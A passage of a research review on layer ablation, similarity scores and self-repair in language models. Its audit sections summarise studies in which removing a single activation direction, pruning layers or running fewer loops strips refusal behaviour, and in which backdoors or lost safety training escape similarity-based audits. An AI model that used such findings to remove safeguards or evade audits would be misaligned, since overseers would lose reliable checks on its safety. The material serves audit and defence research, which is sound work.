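A layer's low similarity score could at best predict damage to one behaviour, because deleting a layer can ruin one behaviour and leave another intact. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) deleted single layers from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the resulting models in several ways.

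| Task | How the model answers | Deletions that did the most harm |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Researchers compare the probabilities it gives to the options | The earliest layers |
| MMLU | It writes out an answer | Middle and deep layers as well |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | Researchers compare probabilities | Early layers, by up to 30 points |
| Finding the value stored with a key | Researchers compare probabilities | The first few layers, by up to 80 points |
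| GSM8K (school mathematics) | It writes out a solution | Layers such as 6, 23 and 35 of Qwen3-8B, by more than 50 points |

The two MMLU rows use the same questions. A score computed from the model's activations on those questions would be the same for both rows, so it could not predict both results.

Layer 35, the last layer of Qwen3-8B, is important for mathematics because of a few of its attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention module. Deleting certain single heads lowered accuracy on GSM8K by about 60 points, while deleting most of the others made little difference. A similarity score for the whole layer averages over all its heads.

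Hinostroza and colleagues found equally large differences between datasets. Deleting layer 14 of OLMo reduced accuracy by about 41% on mathematical instructions but only 1% on coding instructions. Deleting layer 23 of Mistral improved accuracy by about 25% on the mathematical instructions and reduced it by about 6% on the coding instructions. The cosine scores looked much the same on every dataset, which had led other researchers to conclude that a layer's importance hardly depends on the task.

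Deleting layers can also harm perplexity much more than test scores, or the reverse. When Men and colleagues deleted 9 of the 32 layers of a compressed Llama2-7B, perplexity rose from 8.0 to 40.8, while the MMLU score went from 43.2 to 43.4. Gromov and colleagues found that, after fine-tuning, the model's error in predicting text grew slowly and steadily as they deleted more layers, even past the point where MMLU accuracy had collapsed.

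The choice of criterion can even create an apparent difference between tasks. Gromov and colleagues found that deleting any number of layers harmed GSM8K and HellaSwag, and suggested that reasoning needs the deeper layers. Hinostroza and colleagues repeated the experiment on LLaMA-3-8B but chose the layers by measured accuracy. HellaSwag accuracy then stayed above 75% with 22% of the layers gone, compared with 79% for the full model, and GSM8K lost little after two deletions. Some of the original damage therefore came from deleting the wrong layers. (The new method also deleted layers one at a time instead of as a single run, which may account for part of the improvement.)

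### When similarity is a fair screen

A similarity score is most useful when there are too many candidates to test. An engineer who cares only about single layers can usually test each one without a score, but there are far more combinations of layers. Zhang and colleagues count 213,052 ways to delete one or two runs of consecutive layers from a 48-layer model, and estimate that testing them all on 100 scenes would take about 5,920 hours on one graphics processor. Testing only the single runs and adding up the damage would take about 33 hours, and using CKA would take less than one. Even simple tests can be slow on a large model. Hinostroza and colleagues estimate that removing half of a 70-billion-parameter model, using measured accuracy to choose what to remove, would take between one and nine days on two high-end processors.

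In such cases, researchers can use the score to pick candidates and then choose among them with a better test. *SGLP* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses CKA only to split a network into segments of similar layers. It then uses a second score, based on the gradients of the model's error, to choose which layers to delete from each segment, and retrains the network afterward. The gradient score is still an estimate, but unlike CKA it takes the later layers into account.

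The ranking also needs checking on the model in question, since CKA worked on Pythia but not on Amber-7B, and did better on VGGT-Ω than on VGGT. An engineer could delete a random sample of layers, measure the damage to the behaviour that matters, and see whether the score predicts it. The sample should include layers from the middle of the network, because a score can correlate fairly well with damage just by rating the first and last layers as important.

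If the score wrongly marks a layer as important, the engineer misses a chance to make the model smaller. A follow-up test on the right task catches the opposite error, where the score wrongly marks a layer as removable. Without that test, an engineer who trusted the cosine score could have deleted layer 16 of OLMo.

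## Does removing a layer settle whether it matters?

Removing a layer shows how the rest of the network behaves without it, which no similarity score can do. But the result can be misleading. Removal can hurt performance even if the layer computes nothing useful, because later layers receive inputs unlike those they received in training. It can also have little effect on performance even if the layer does important work, because other parts of the network compensate.

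### What to put in the layer's place

A residual layer adds an update to the stream, and an ablation substitutes something else for that update. Researchers use several substitutes.

| Method | What takes the place of the update |
|---|---|
| Deletion, or zero ablation | Nothing: the residual path carries the input forward alone |
| Mean ablation | The layer's average update over a reference set of inputs |
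| Resample ablation | The layer's update on some other input |
| Counterfactual ablation | Its update on a matched input with a different right answer |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that keeps the model's error lowest |

Removing a layer sets its output to zero, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. Suppose one part of a network writes st − 5 to a coordinate, the next layer always adds 5, and the readout takes the sign. Deleting that layer leaves st − 5, which is always negative, so the network gets only half the inputs right. Mean ablation replaces the layer's output with its average, which is also 5, so nothing changes. The two results differ because the network needs the constant, but the layer computes nothing about the input.

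*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the reference set. This helps isolate one skill, but it makes the result depend on the reference set. If every reference text is in English, mean ablation preserves whatever the layer contributes to all English text.

Resample ablation replaces a layer's activation with one the layer produces for a different input, so it can add false information as well as remove true information. Optimal ablation, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares with the other methods, uses the constant that does the least damage. Any extra damage from using zero or the mean therefore comes from the choice of constant.

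Even a well-chosen substitute disturbs the stream, and some places in a network may be fragile to any disturbance of that size. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this in image classifiers. They ablated one module at a time by replacing its output with its mean, then repeated each test with a control that shuffled the values of the resulting change among the neurons. The control disturbs the stream at the same place and by the same amount, but in a direction unrelated to what the module computed.

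In MambaVision-T, which mixes attention with another kind of module, ablating one module lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. Shuffled controls did almost exactly the same damage, with a 90% confidence interval of −0.044 to +0.016 points for the average difference. In DeiT-Small, which uses only attention, the real ablations did up to 4.2 points more damage than the controls, so the test can detect lost content when it matters. The MambaVision-T comparison is weaker evidence because the ablations did so little damage. Still, ranking its modules by ablation damage would mostly have reflected how sensitive their positions were.

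### Self-repair

Ablating a layer can also understate its importance when later layers compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, using 1,209 factual prompts. They measured each layer's effect on the logit, the score that the model turns into a probability, of the model's preferred answer. A layer's direct effect is the amount its own update adds to the logit, and its total effect is the amount the logit falls after ablation. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, though one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation also harms any later layers that use the update.

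The later layers had changed their contributions. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to add more to the answer. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect. Some late MLPs that normally lower the preferred answer's logit also lowered it less after the ablation. For middle layers, the two changes together reversed about 70% of the drop in the logit that ablation caused. Researchers had suspected that dropout caused similar behaviour in GPT-2 Small, but this model was trained without dropout.

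Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same behaviour for single attention heads, in several model families and on ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from the model dividing the final residual stream by a measure of its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the division leaves everything else larger.

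Whether self-repair makes an ablation understate a layer's importance depends on how the repair works. Suppose a layer adds 1 to a logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.3. If a later layer always subtracts 0.7 times whatever the first layer adds, the first layer's net contribution is only 0.3, and the ablation measures it correctly. If the later layer instead adds 0.7 only when the first layer is missing, the ablation misses most of the first layer's contribution.

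A single deletion cannot show whether a dormant backup switched on or an existing opposing force was released, so Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, changed the signal gradually. In each of four language models, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the model's verdict on whether a statement was true. They moved those neurons step by step from their normal values to their values for the opposite verdict. The response of a backup that switches on would stay flat and then rise. Instead, 68 of the 81 later directions tested responded roughly in proportion to the change, and 52 of those counteracted the signal. They conclude that apparent self-repair is the release of an opposing force that was there before the ablation. This is good evidence for opposing forces in that task, but they selected directions linked to words for truth and falsity,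 so their sample does not show how common dormant backups are elsewhere.

### Two layers that cover for each other

Deleting layers one at a time can completely miss a function that they perform. Suppose the network that must output st contains two layers, A and B, instead of one. Each adds st to the third coordinate of (10s, 10t, 0), and the readout takes that coordinate's sign.

In a second network, A is the same but B adds st − z, where z is the current value of the third coordinate. If A has already written st there, B adds nothing.

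| Layers removed | Third coordinate, B a duplicate | Third coordinate, B a backup | Accuracy in either network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2st | st | 100% |
| A | st | st | 100% |
| B | st | st | 100% |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Each layer has a necessity of 0, and the pair has a necessity of 1, counting only accuracy above chance. B is a backup that leaves every input unchanged while A is present. Its CKA is then 1, its cosine score is 0, and deleting it has no effect, but the network depends on it once A is removed.

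Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has several causes, each sufficient by itself. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability methods systematically miss such causes because they test what would happen if each one were removed separately.

In a well-studied case, GPT-2 Small reads a text such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and predicts "Mary". Three attention heads do much of the copying of the name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the right name's lead over the wrong one is originally 2.57, and that removing all three heads changes it by only 0.28. Removing eight known backup heads as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

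Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in the intact model cannot always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. To tell them apart, they first remove the main heads, then ablate each remaining head and measure how much its effect has grown. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. But the analyst must already know which main heads to remove.

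Duplicates also make the results of a search depend on its order. An algorithm that tries removing parts one by one, and restores any whose removal does harm, will delete whichever of A and B it tests first and keep the other. Finding B in the result therefore does not show that the model relied on B rather than A. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran such a search repeatedly on five Pythia models for a simple copying task. The search returned different sets of connections each time, but they found no reliable evidence that these sets computed different things.

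### The cost of testing combinations

In a model with 32 layers, there are 32 ways to remove one layer, 496 ways to remove two and 4,960 ways to remove three. If each test takes a minute, testing all the single layers takes about half an hour, all the pairs about eight hours, and all the triples about three and a half days. Testing every set of eight layers would take 20 years.

Removing one layer at a time is a poor test of whether layers matter, because the harm often compounds when several are removed. In *Searching for Task-Specific Vision Paths* (2026), skipping one block of a vision-language model lowered accuracy by 0.14 points. Skipping two, three and four blocks that had each looked safe to skip alone lowered it by 0.95, 2.97 and 3.72 points. When Kousar and Zia removed all the modules of one type at once, the harm was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the harms from single removals. Shuffled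 changes of the same size compounded much less, so the lost content mattered in this case, even though single removals had shown little effect.

Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, grouped neighbouring layers in pairs to make exhaustive testing feasible. They evaluated about 53,000 pruned versions of four language models. Each model had three to five critical groups, meaning that removing any one of them more than doubled perplexity. Removing two nearby non-critical groups together did more harm than the two separate removals combined. This extra harm faded over roughly three to six layers of separation and almost vanished beyond ten. It remained when they replaced the layers' updates with their means instead of zero, which suggests that it came from the lost computation and not from the choice of zero as the replacement.

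An analyst with limited time could therefore test nearby pairs of layers first. A 32-layer model has 171 pairs at most six layers apart. But Su and colleagues measured perplexity, and the layer that backs up a rare skill could be further away.

A formula can also estimate the damage from removing each set of layers. *LLM Compression by Block Removal with Constrained Binary Optimization* (Jansen, Rausch and colleagues, 2026) uses one from the physics of interacting magnets to rank many sets efficiently. When Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was cut in half, the version pruned this way scored almost 23 points higher on MMLU than versions pruned by rival methods. But Su and colleagues found that a formula based on the effects of removing single layers and pairs could choose critical layers for removal, because once a model has failed, removing another layer adds little damage. A formula can suggest which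 sets to test, but it cannot rule out a backup that appears only when three layers are missing.

### Replacement, interchange, deletion and averaging

Deletion also doesn't test whether two layers do the same job, which is another common meaning of "redundant". Garcia compares it with three other tests:

- Replacement copies one layer's weights into the other's place. He tries both directions and keeps the worse result.
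- Interchange makes the two layers trade places, so both still run.
- Averaging merges two layers by taking the mean of their weights.

The tests can disagree even in simple cases. If one layer adds (0, 1, 0) to the residual stream and the next adds (0, 0, 1), swapping them changes nothing, but replacing one with the other loses an update. Averaging two layers' weights can fail even when the layers compute the same function, because their weights may be arranged differently. In GPT-2-Medium, deleting layer 5 raised perplexity by 5.1%, while merging layers 4 and 5, the pair that matched best under the replacement test, raised it by 677%.

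Garcia then used several criteria to choose layers of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, deleted those layers without retraining, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| How the layers were chosen | Qwen3-8B, 1 layer | Qwen3-8B, 3 layers | Llama-3.1-8B, 1 layer | Llama-3.1-8B, 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange | +2.5% | +10.2% | +9.2% | +40.3% |
| Replacement | +11.2% | +48.1% | +9.2% | +39.1% |
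| CKA | +9.6% | +24.3% | n/a | n/a |
| Input–output cosine score | +2.5% | +20.3% | +24.1% | +489.5% |
| Measured perplexity, one removal at a time | +2.5% | +11.2% | +9.2% | +28.3% |
| Random choice | +6.6% | +17.2% | +20.2% | +40.4% |

On Qwen3-8B, interchange picked layer 17, CKA picked layer 7 and replacement picked layer 32. CKA's choice did more harm than the random one. The cosine score found the best single layer there but chose disastrously on Llama-3.1-8B. (The interchange result for three layers of Qwen3-8B comes from a version that kept the deletions close together. Spreading them out cost 15.3%.)

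The two swap tests tied on Llama-3.1-8B, although they picked out different layers. Garcia notes that replacing a layer with its neighbour did little harm for most pairs in that model, whereas in Qwen3-8B even the best pair was a poor match. But when three layers were deleted, the random choice did about as well as the layers picked out by either test, so the tie is weak evidence that both tests had found redundant layers.

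Two layers can be interchangeable and still depend on each other. If each doubles the stream, swapping them doesn't change the output, but the second adds twice as much as it would without the first. Kim and Lim's connected component measures this dependence directly. Garcia argues for interchange on the grounds that if the order of two layers hardly matters, each must work almost independently of the other, so removing the weaker one should do limited harm. This doesn't follow in general, but Garcia presents it as a heuristic and relies on the deletion results to support it.

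Those results also show that a criterion can rank layers well overall and still pick poor ones to remove. In a separate test on Qwen3-8B, replacement scores had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the damage from single deletions, compared with 0.57 for interchange and 0.35 for CKA. Yet replacement's first choice of layer to remove was the worst of the three. An engineer removing a few layers needs to know which ones matter least, and a high correlation over all layers is weak evidence that a criterion identifies them correctly.

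### Putting a component back

Restoring a component after an ablation shows how much it can contribute without its partner. Makou and colleagues describe removing a component from a working run as a test of necessity and restoring one to a damaged run as a test of sufficiency.

In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) combined removal with restoration, a design borrowed from gene-knockout experiments. They trained a language model with 781 million parameters and four parallel residual streams, numbered 0 to 3. At each layer, they set two streams to zero, measured how much the model's predictions changed, and then restored one of the two. Recovery is the share of that change that the restoration reversed.

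Streams 0 and 2 could largely replace each other. Restoring only stream 0 gave 81% recovery, and restoring only stream 2 gave 75%. The gap was larger for streams 1 and 3, with 82% recovery from restoring only stream 3 and 67% from restoring only stream 1. This asymmetry appeared in layers where the streams had high CKA with one another. CKA gives the same score whichever representation comes first, so it cannot show which of two streams the model uses more.

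The result is a matter of degree, because even stream 1 restored most of the predictions. It also comes from one fairly weak model, tested only with zero ablation. Peng and colleagues compared parallel streams within a layer, so they did not test whether successive layers with high CKA are interchangeable.

### Redundant for which purpose?

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, argue that redundancy depends on the calibration (the measure and data used to choose which layers to remove) and is not a fixed property of a model. They pruned three 8-billion-parameter models with seven search methods and two calibrations. One calibration minimised perplexity on web text, and the other kept the model's preference for the right answers to commonsense questions as strong as possible. The first tended to remove runs of middle and late layers, while the second spread its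 deletions out.

The difference was extreme when they deleted the nine layers of Qwen3-8B that had done the least harm individually:

| Layers deleted | Mean perplexity on three collections of text | Mean accuracy on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6 | 74.1% |
| Nine, chosen by perplexity | 32.4 | 54.7% |
| Nine, chosen by commonsense questions | 54,071 | 53.3% |

Removing the second set of nine layers ruined the model's ability to predict text, but accuracy was only about a point lower than after removing the first set. Judged by accuracy alone, the two sets would have seemed about equally removable.

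The evidence is weaker for accuracy than for perplexity. Changing the calibration moved mean accuracy by at most 5.8 points, while changing the search method moved it by up to 7.5. Kim and colleagues also changed the measure and the data together, so they cannot tell which change mattered, and they used only one random seed per experiment.

### Why repair answers a different question

Any repair after a deletion, including retraining, produces a different network from the original. Su and colleagues show that a repair can also change which layers are best to remove. They replace each run of deleted layers with a fitted linear map. The table gives the results for deleting 12 of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

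| Layers deleted | Repaired? | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 13.7 |
| Best set without repair | No | 84.2 |
| The same set | Yes | 44.1 |
| Best set with repair | Yes | 35.1 |
| Run chosen by cosine similarity | Yes | 94.0 |

At this level of pruning, deleting several separate runs of layers works best without repair, because removing neighbours together does extra harm. In the four models, the best choice with repair was a single run, or a run and one more piece. One map can replace a whole run, including the interactions among its layers. A group of layers can therefore contribute a lot to the original model and still be easy to replace.

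Retraining can also teach the remaining layers the missing function. Garcia found that 200 steps of fine-tuning recovered 48–60% of the perplexity a Qwen3-8B model had lost to pruning. This shows how much the shortened model could relearn in that time, not how much the deleted layers had contributed. Longer training might have recovered more.

### What a claim of necessity should contain

As well as naming the model, the part ablated, the behaviour, the test inputs and any retraining or other repair, a claim that a layer is necessary should specify:

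- what took the layer's place, including the reference data for a mean or a resampled activation
- the scores before and after the ablation, and the score for guessing
- which other parts were missing at the time
- how much damage a control disturbance of the same size did at the same place

For example, a researcher might replace layer 16's update with its mean over 10,000 web texts, keeping every other layer in place and not retraining the model. Accuracy on a set of four-option science questions might then fall from 80% to 27%, while a shuffled disturbance of the same size lowers it only to 76%. This would support the claim that the model needs what layer 16 computes to answer those questions correctly.

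A researcher who claims that a layer is unnecessary needs to report the same details, as well as which combinations of other layers they tested removing. Without such tests, a harmless deletion shows only that the model can do without this layer when all the others remain.

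## What can a model audit miss if it relies on similarity scores?

Skipping a layer in an audit doesn't change the model, so an auditor who skips the wrong one gets no warning, whereas an engineer who deletes the wrong layer usually sees the model perform worse. How much this matters depends on how far auditors rely on similarity scores. Security researchers have proposed and tested several uses for these scores, but their papers describe experiments, not audits by developers or regulators.

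### How security research uses the scores

The best-documented use of similarity scores in model audits is checking whether one language model derives from another, for example when a company suspects a competitor of fine-tuning and renaming its model. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes running 200 texts through both models, recording the activations at the last token in layer 18, and computing the CKA between the two sets. Models derived from Llama-2-7B had an average CKA of 0.997 with it, while unrelated models averaged 0.222.

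A later test was much less favourable to CKA. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 source models with 56 candidates from seven families. The method recognised every derived model, but it also classed every independent one as derived. The 672 unrelated pairs had an average CKA of 0.73, and all of them scored at least 0.5, the threshold for calling two models related.

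Chance agreement, which inflates standard CKA when there are only 200 inputs, explained part of the high similarity between unrelated models. But in a comparison of 14 models, the unbiased estimator lowered the average for unrelated pairs only from 0.72 to 0.65. One base model was still closer to an unrelated model (0.685) than to its own instruction-tuned version (0.674). Tang and colleagues suggest that models trained on similar data for similar tasks learn to represent text in similar ways. When they reset the weights of seven unrelated models to random values, the average unbiased CKA between the models fell from 0.69 to 0.46, so shared architecture cannot explain all of the similarity.

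It isn't clear why the two studies found such different scores for unrelated models. They compared different models and may have prepared the activations differently. Scores from *AttnDiff* (2026), which compares attention patterns instead of layer activations, also differed between studies. The paper reports averages for unrelated models of 0.16 with CKA, 0.24 with SVCCA and 0.31 with CCA, but when Tang and colleagues tested the same method with CKA, unrelated models averaged 0.75. A threshold that works on one collection of models may therefore fail on another.

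Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose using CKA to plan security tests. An image altered to fool one classifier often fools others, so attackers can use their own model to develop an attack. Cox and Bunzel suggest testing a classifier with attacks built on at least one similar network (CKA of about 0.55 or more) and at least one dissimilar network (CKA of about 0.35 or less). They cite an earlier study as evidence that CKA can estimate how well attacks transfer.

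*The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) gives little support for using similarity scores to predict whether attacks will transfer between models. It compared 20 image classifiers and found no attack whose success was consistently correlated with CKA across models. A decision tree that used the similarity scores and the networks' layer counts predicted success with almost no error for two groups of attacks. But those attacks nearly all succeeded 92–94% of the time, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so always guessing the average would also have given a very small error.

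CKA may be badly suited to auditing a fine-tuned model against its base. In the REEF experiments, a group of models that included Llama-2-7B's chat version and a version for programming had an average CKA score of 0.997 against the base model. A score that hardly drops after so much retraining is useful for recognising related models, but not for detecting changes in behaviour. Two methods use other evidence for this comparison. *Watch the Weights* (2025) compares the weights of the two models, and *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) has an AI agent question both and compare their answers.

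The nearest example of a security study using CKA to judge layers is *No Free Efficiency* (Liu, Sakuma and colleagues, 2026). It found that several more efficient training methods left models easier to attack, and used CKA between layers to help explain why. In image classifiers trained on small, carefully selected datasets, the late layers resembled one another more, which Liu and colleagues took to mean that these layers "contribute limited additional feature refinement". They used this inference to explain why the models were easier to attack, not to decide which layers an audit could skip.

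Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, chooses layers by a criterion closer to an auditor's purpose. His scanner looks for signs that a model has lost its safety training, using the layer between 40% and 80% of the way through the model that best separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Behaviour that depends on a few directions

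Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests, and this behaviour can depend on a tiny part of the activation space. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that removing one direction from a model's activations could make it refuse far less often. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, from declining dangerous requests to declining requests that lack necessary details. The directions for different kinds typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6. Removing the safety direction suppressed safety refusals, but much of the refusal of incomplete or impossible requests remained. Removing a direction computed from all 11 kinds suppressed refusal broadly.

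Those experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. Two studies of newer models suggest that the finding still holds in part:

- Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, removed one direction from the model Ouro-1.4B. Its refusal rate on harmful requests dropped from 95% to 13%.
- Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Pushing its activations along one direction reversed 39% of refusals when the original reasoning stayed in place, and 94% when the model wrote new reasoning during the intervention.

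In the reasoning model, the written reasoning helps maintain a refusal. An auditor who examined only the activations at one point would miss this effect.

A behaviour that depends on few directions does not necessarily have a low-variance signal. But the variance along a direction depends on the inputs, and ordinary text contains few harmful requests. Suppose that activations along a refusal direction have one value for harmful requests and another, a distance m away, for everything else. If a share q of the inputs is harmful, the variance along that direction is

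q(1 − q)m²

Suppose a model's refusal signal is a component that differs by m, on average, between harmful and harmless inputs. The variance this difference produces is m²/4 in a sample with equal numbers of each, but about m²/1,000, or 250 times smaller, in ordinary text with one harmful input in 1,000. When noise replaces a small component, CKA drops in proportion to the square of that component's variance. If the rest of the representation varies about as much in both samples, the drop will be about 60,000 times smaller on the ordinary text. The score on that text could stay almost perfect even if the refusal signal had disappeared.

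Measuring the relevant direction itself avoids this problem, but it can still give false reassurance, because a model can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones without refusing them. Messenger's scanner measures how many standard deviations separate the two kinds of request, and passes a model if the separation is above 3.5. One fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B had a separation of 5.45, and its direction was largely unchanged, but it complied with 97% of harmful test requests. Across 14 models, though, those with greater separation did tend to comply less (a correlation of −0.55).

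### Behaviour that the test inputs never trigger

A behaviour may also be completely absent from the audit inputs. If it occurs on a share p of inputs, the probability that a random sample of n inputs never triggers it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 inputs, a sample of 5,000 has a 61% chance of missing it. The auditor would need about 30,000 inputs for a 95% chance of including it. REEF used 200 inputs, and a sample of that size would miss the behaviour 98% of the time.

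Even if the sample includes the behaviour, a single unusual input among 30,000 may hardly change the score. An auditor would be more likely to find the behaviour by looking at the most extreme inputs individually than by reading only the overall score.

Random sampling helps even less with a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger. In *The Platonic Defense*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) study backdoors in image encoders, the networks that turn images into representations for other systems to use. They assume that a compromised encoder represents ordinary images almost exactly as a clean one would. If so, the CKA between the two encoders on ordinary images would normally be close to 1, however many images the auditor used.

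Ablation can also miss a component that acts only when the trigger is present, because removing it changes nothing on ordinary images. Chen and colleagues therefore test whether the suspect encoder's representation of each incoming image is compatible with those of several trusted encoders. This can catch a trigger that no auditor anticipated, but only once someone uses it, and only if the trusted encoders are sound.

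### Models of unknown origin

Similarity scores are harder to interpret when nobody knows how a model was trained, as the retrained heatmaps of Davari and colleagues showed. An auditor may also have nothing suitable to compare the model with. The method in *Watch the Weights* requires the base model's weights, which are not always available, and by the paper's own account it is not robust against an adversary who knows about it. Comparing the model with some other well-tested model doesn't solve the problem, because a high CKA can come from common descent, similar training or too few inputs, as the results of Tang and colleagues show. None of these justifies assuming that the new model will pass the tests that the reference model passed.

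An auditor may not be able to rely on the model's label either. In Messenger's tests, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a standard instruction-tuned model, complied with 95% of harmful requests. His scanner did flag this model, with a separation of only 1.39.

### Safety behaviour that disappears with a layer

In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) used a similarity score, the input–output cosine, to choose which layers to delete from four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. They removed between 12.5% and 25% of each model's layers. The models refused between 66% and 97% of unsafe requests before the deletions and between 29% and 51% afterwards. A sixth of the texts used to compute the scores came from a collection of harmful and harmless requests, so including relevant inputs did not prevent the drop in refusals.

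Besides the damage to safety, all four models lost almost all their ability to do school mathematics and call software functions, so a broad set of tests would have revealed a problem. Dhoka and colleagues identified refusals by looking for typical phrases and did not judge whether the other answers were harmful, so some of those answers may have been useless.

Retraining made the loss of refusals easier to overlook. The original Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 97% of unsafe requests, but also 51% of harmless ones. After the researchers removed a quarter of its layers and retrained it without safety examples, it refused 50% of unsafe requests and 6% of harmless ones. The study's combined safety score, which averages the share of unsafe requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered, was 73% for the original model and 72% for the retrained one. An auditor who saw only this score would not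 know that the model now refused about half as many unsafe requests.

Azizi and colleagues found a case in which refusal declined much faster than general ability. They studied recurrent-depth models, which pass activations through the same block of layers several times. Running fewer loops saves computation and leaves the weights unchanged.

| Model | Loops | Accuracy on school mathematics | Harmful requests it helped with |
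|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 4 (normal) | 77.5% | 3.8% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 2 | 69.2% | 20.5% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 1 | 30.8% | 62.2% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 4 (normal) | 80.0% | 3.5% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 2 | 78.3% | 5.4% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 1 | 51.7% | 34.4% |

With two loops, the smaller model kept 89% of its math accuracy but helped with more than five times as many harmful requests. The larger model changed much less. In the smaller model, a linear probe could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests after a single loop almost as well as at full depth, but the model no longer acted reliably on that distinction.

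This experiment is only indirect evidence about deleting layers. When Azizi and colleagues stopped an ordinary model, Qwen3-1.7B, three-quarters of the way through its layers, its math accuracy fell from 73% to below 1%, a loss too large for anyone to mistake for harmless.

Research on removing individual weights rather than whole layers shows that the effect on safety depends on how the weights are chosen. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) pruned Llama-2-7B-Chat at a ratio of 0.3. After pruning with a standard method, the model failed to refuse 35% of the requests it should have refused, compared with 22% after pruning with a method designed to protect refusal. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), pruning aimed at unsafe behaviour raised the refusal rate on a set of harmful requests from 55.7% to 93.2%.

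Pruning can also make a model less truthful. *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (2025) tested whether a linear probe could tell true statements from false ones. The probe's average accuracy fell from 93% before pruning to between 82% and 86% after, depending on the pruning method. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, also fell when half the weights were removed. The TruthfulQA result is more direct evidence because it comes from the model's own answers.

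### When a cheap screen is worth using

Similarity scores take little compute, do not require an auditor to have a list of behaviours to look for, and can narrow a search. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) ran the REEF method on 34 models and ranked the possible sources of each suspect model by CKA. The right source came first in 15 of 22 cases and in the top three in 21. This ranking worked much better than a fixed threshold, and it would let an investigator concentrate on three candidates.

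Similarity scores save less time when the auditor already knows which behaviour to test. Messenger's activation scan took 10 to 40 seconds per model, and testing the model's answers to 20 harmful requests took another two to three minutes. At that speed, an auditor could delete each layer of a 32-layer model in turn, repeating the 20 requests each time, in one to two hours. The scores are more useful for comparing many models.

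An unexpected score can therefore justify a closer look, but a reassuring one should not rule a layer out. The work could proceed in this order:

1. **Screen by similarity.** Compute unbiased CKA and Procrustes distance separately on general text, on inputs that should trigger the behaviours of interest, and on similar inputs that should not. Use the scores to decide which layers to test first. Also test some randomly chosen layers that the scores suggest are unimportant, to find out how often the screen is wrong.
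2. **Ablate on the behaviours that matter.** Count refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately, and check that the remaining answers make sense. Let a reasoning model write new reasoning after each ablation, because keeping its old reasoning could hide the effect. Twenty requests are enough only for a first look. If the model refuses all 20, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With 260 requests, the limit is about 1%. The usual faults of ablation, such as self-repair, still apply.
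3. **Test combinations.** *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) copied parts of safety-trained models into versions without that training. MLPs in the middle of the network transferred most of the refusal behaviour, but adding more safety-trained MLPs sometimes reduced refusal. An auditor could start with pairs and small groups of layers around those that mattered in the single tests.
4. **Report the inputs and the method.** Besides the details that any claim of necessity needs, state where the inputs came from, how many there were, and which score and estimator produced the ranking. The report should also state how rare a behaviour the sample could have caught. For example, 30,000 random inputs have only a 26% chance of including a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000.

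## How do other fields find the critical parts of a complex system?

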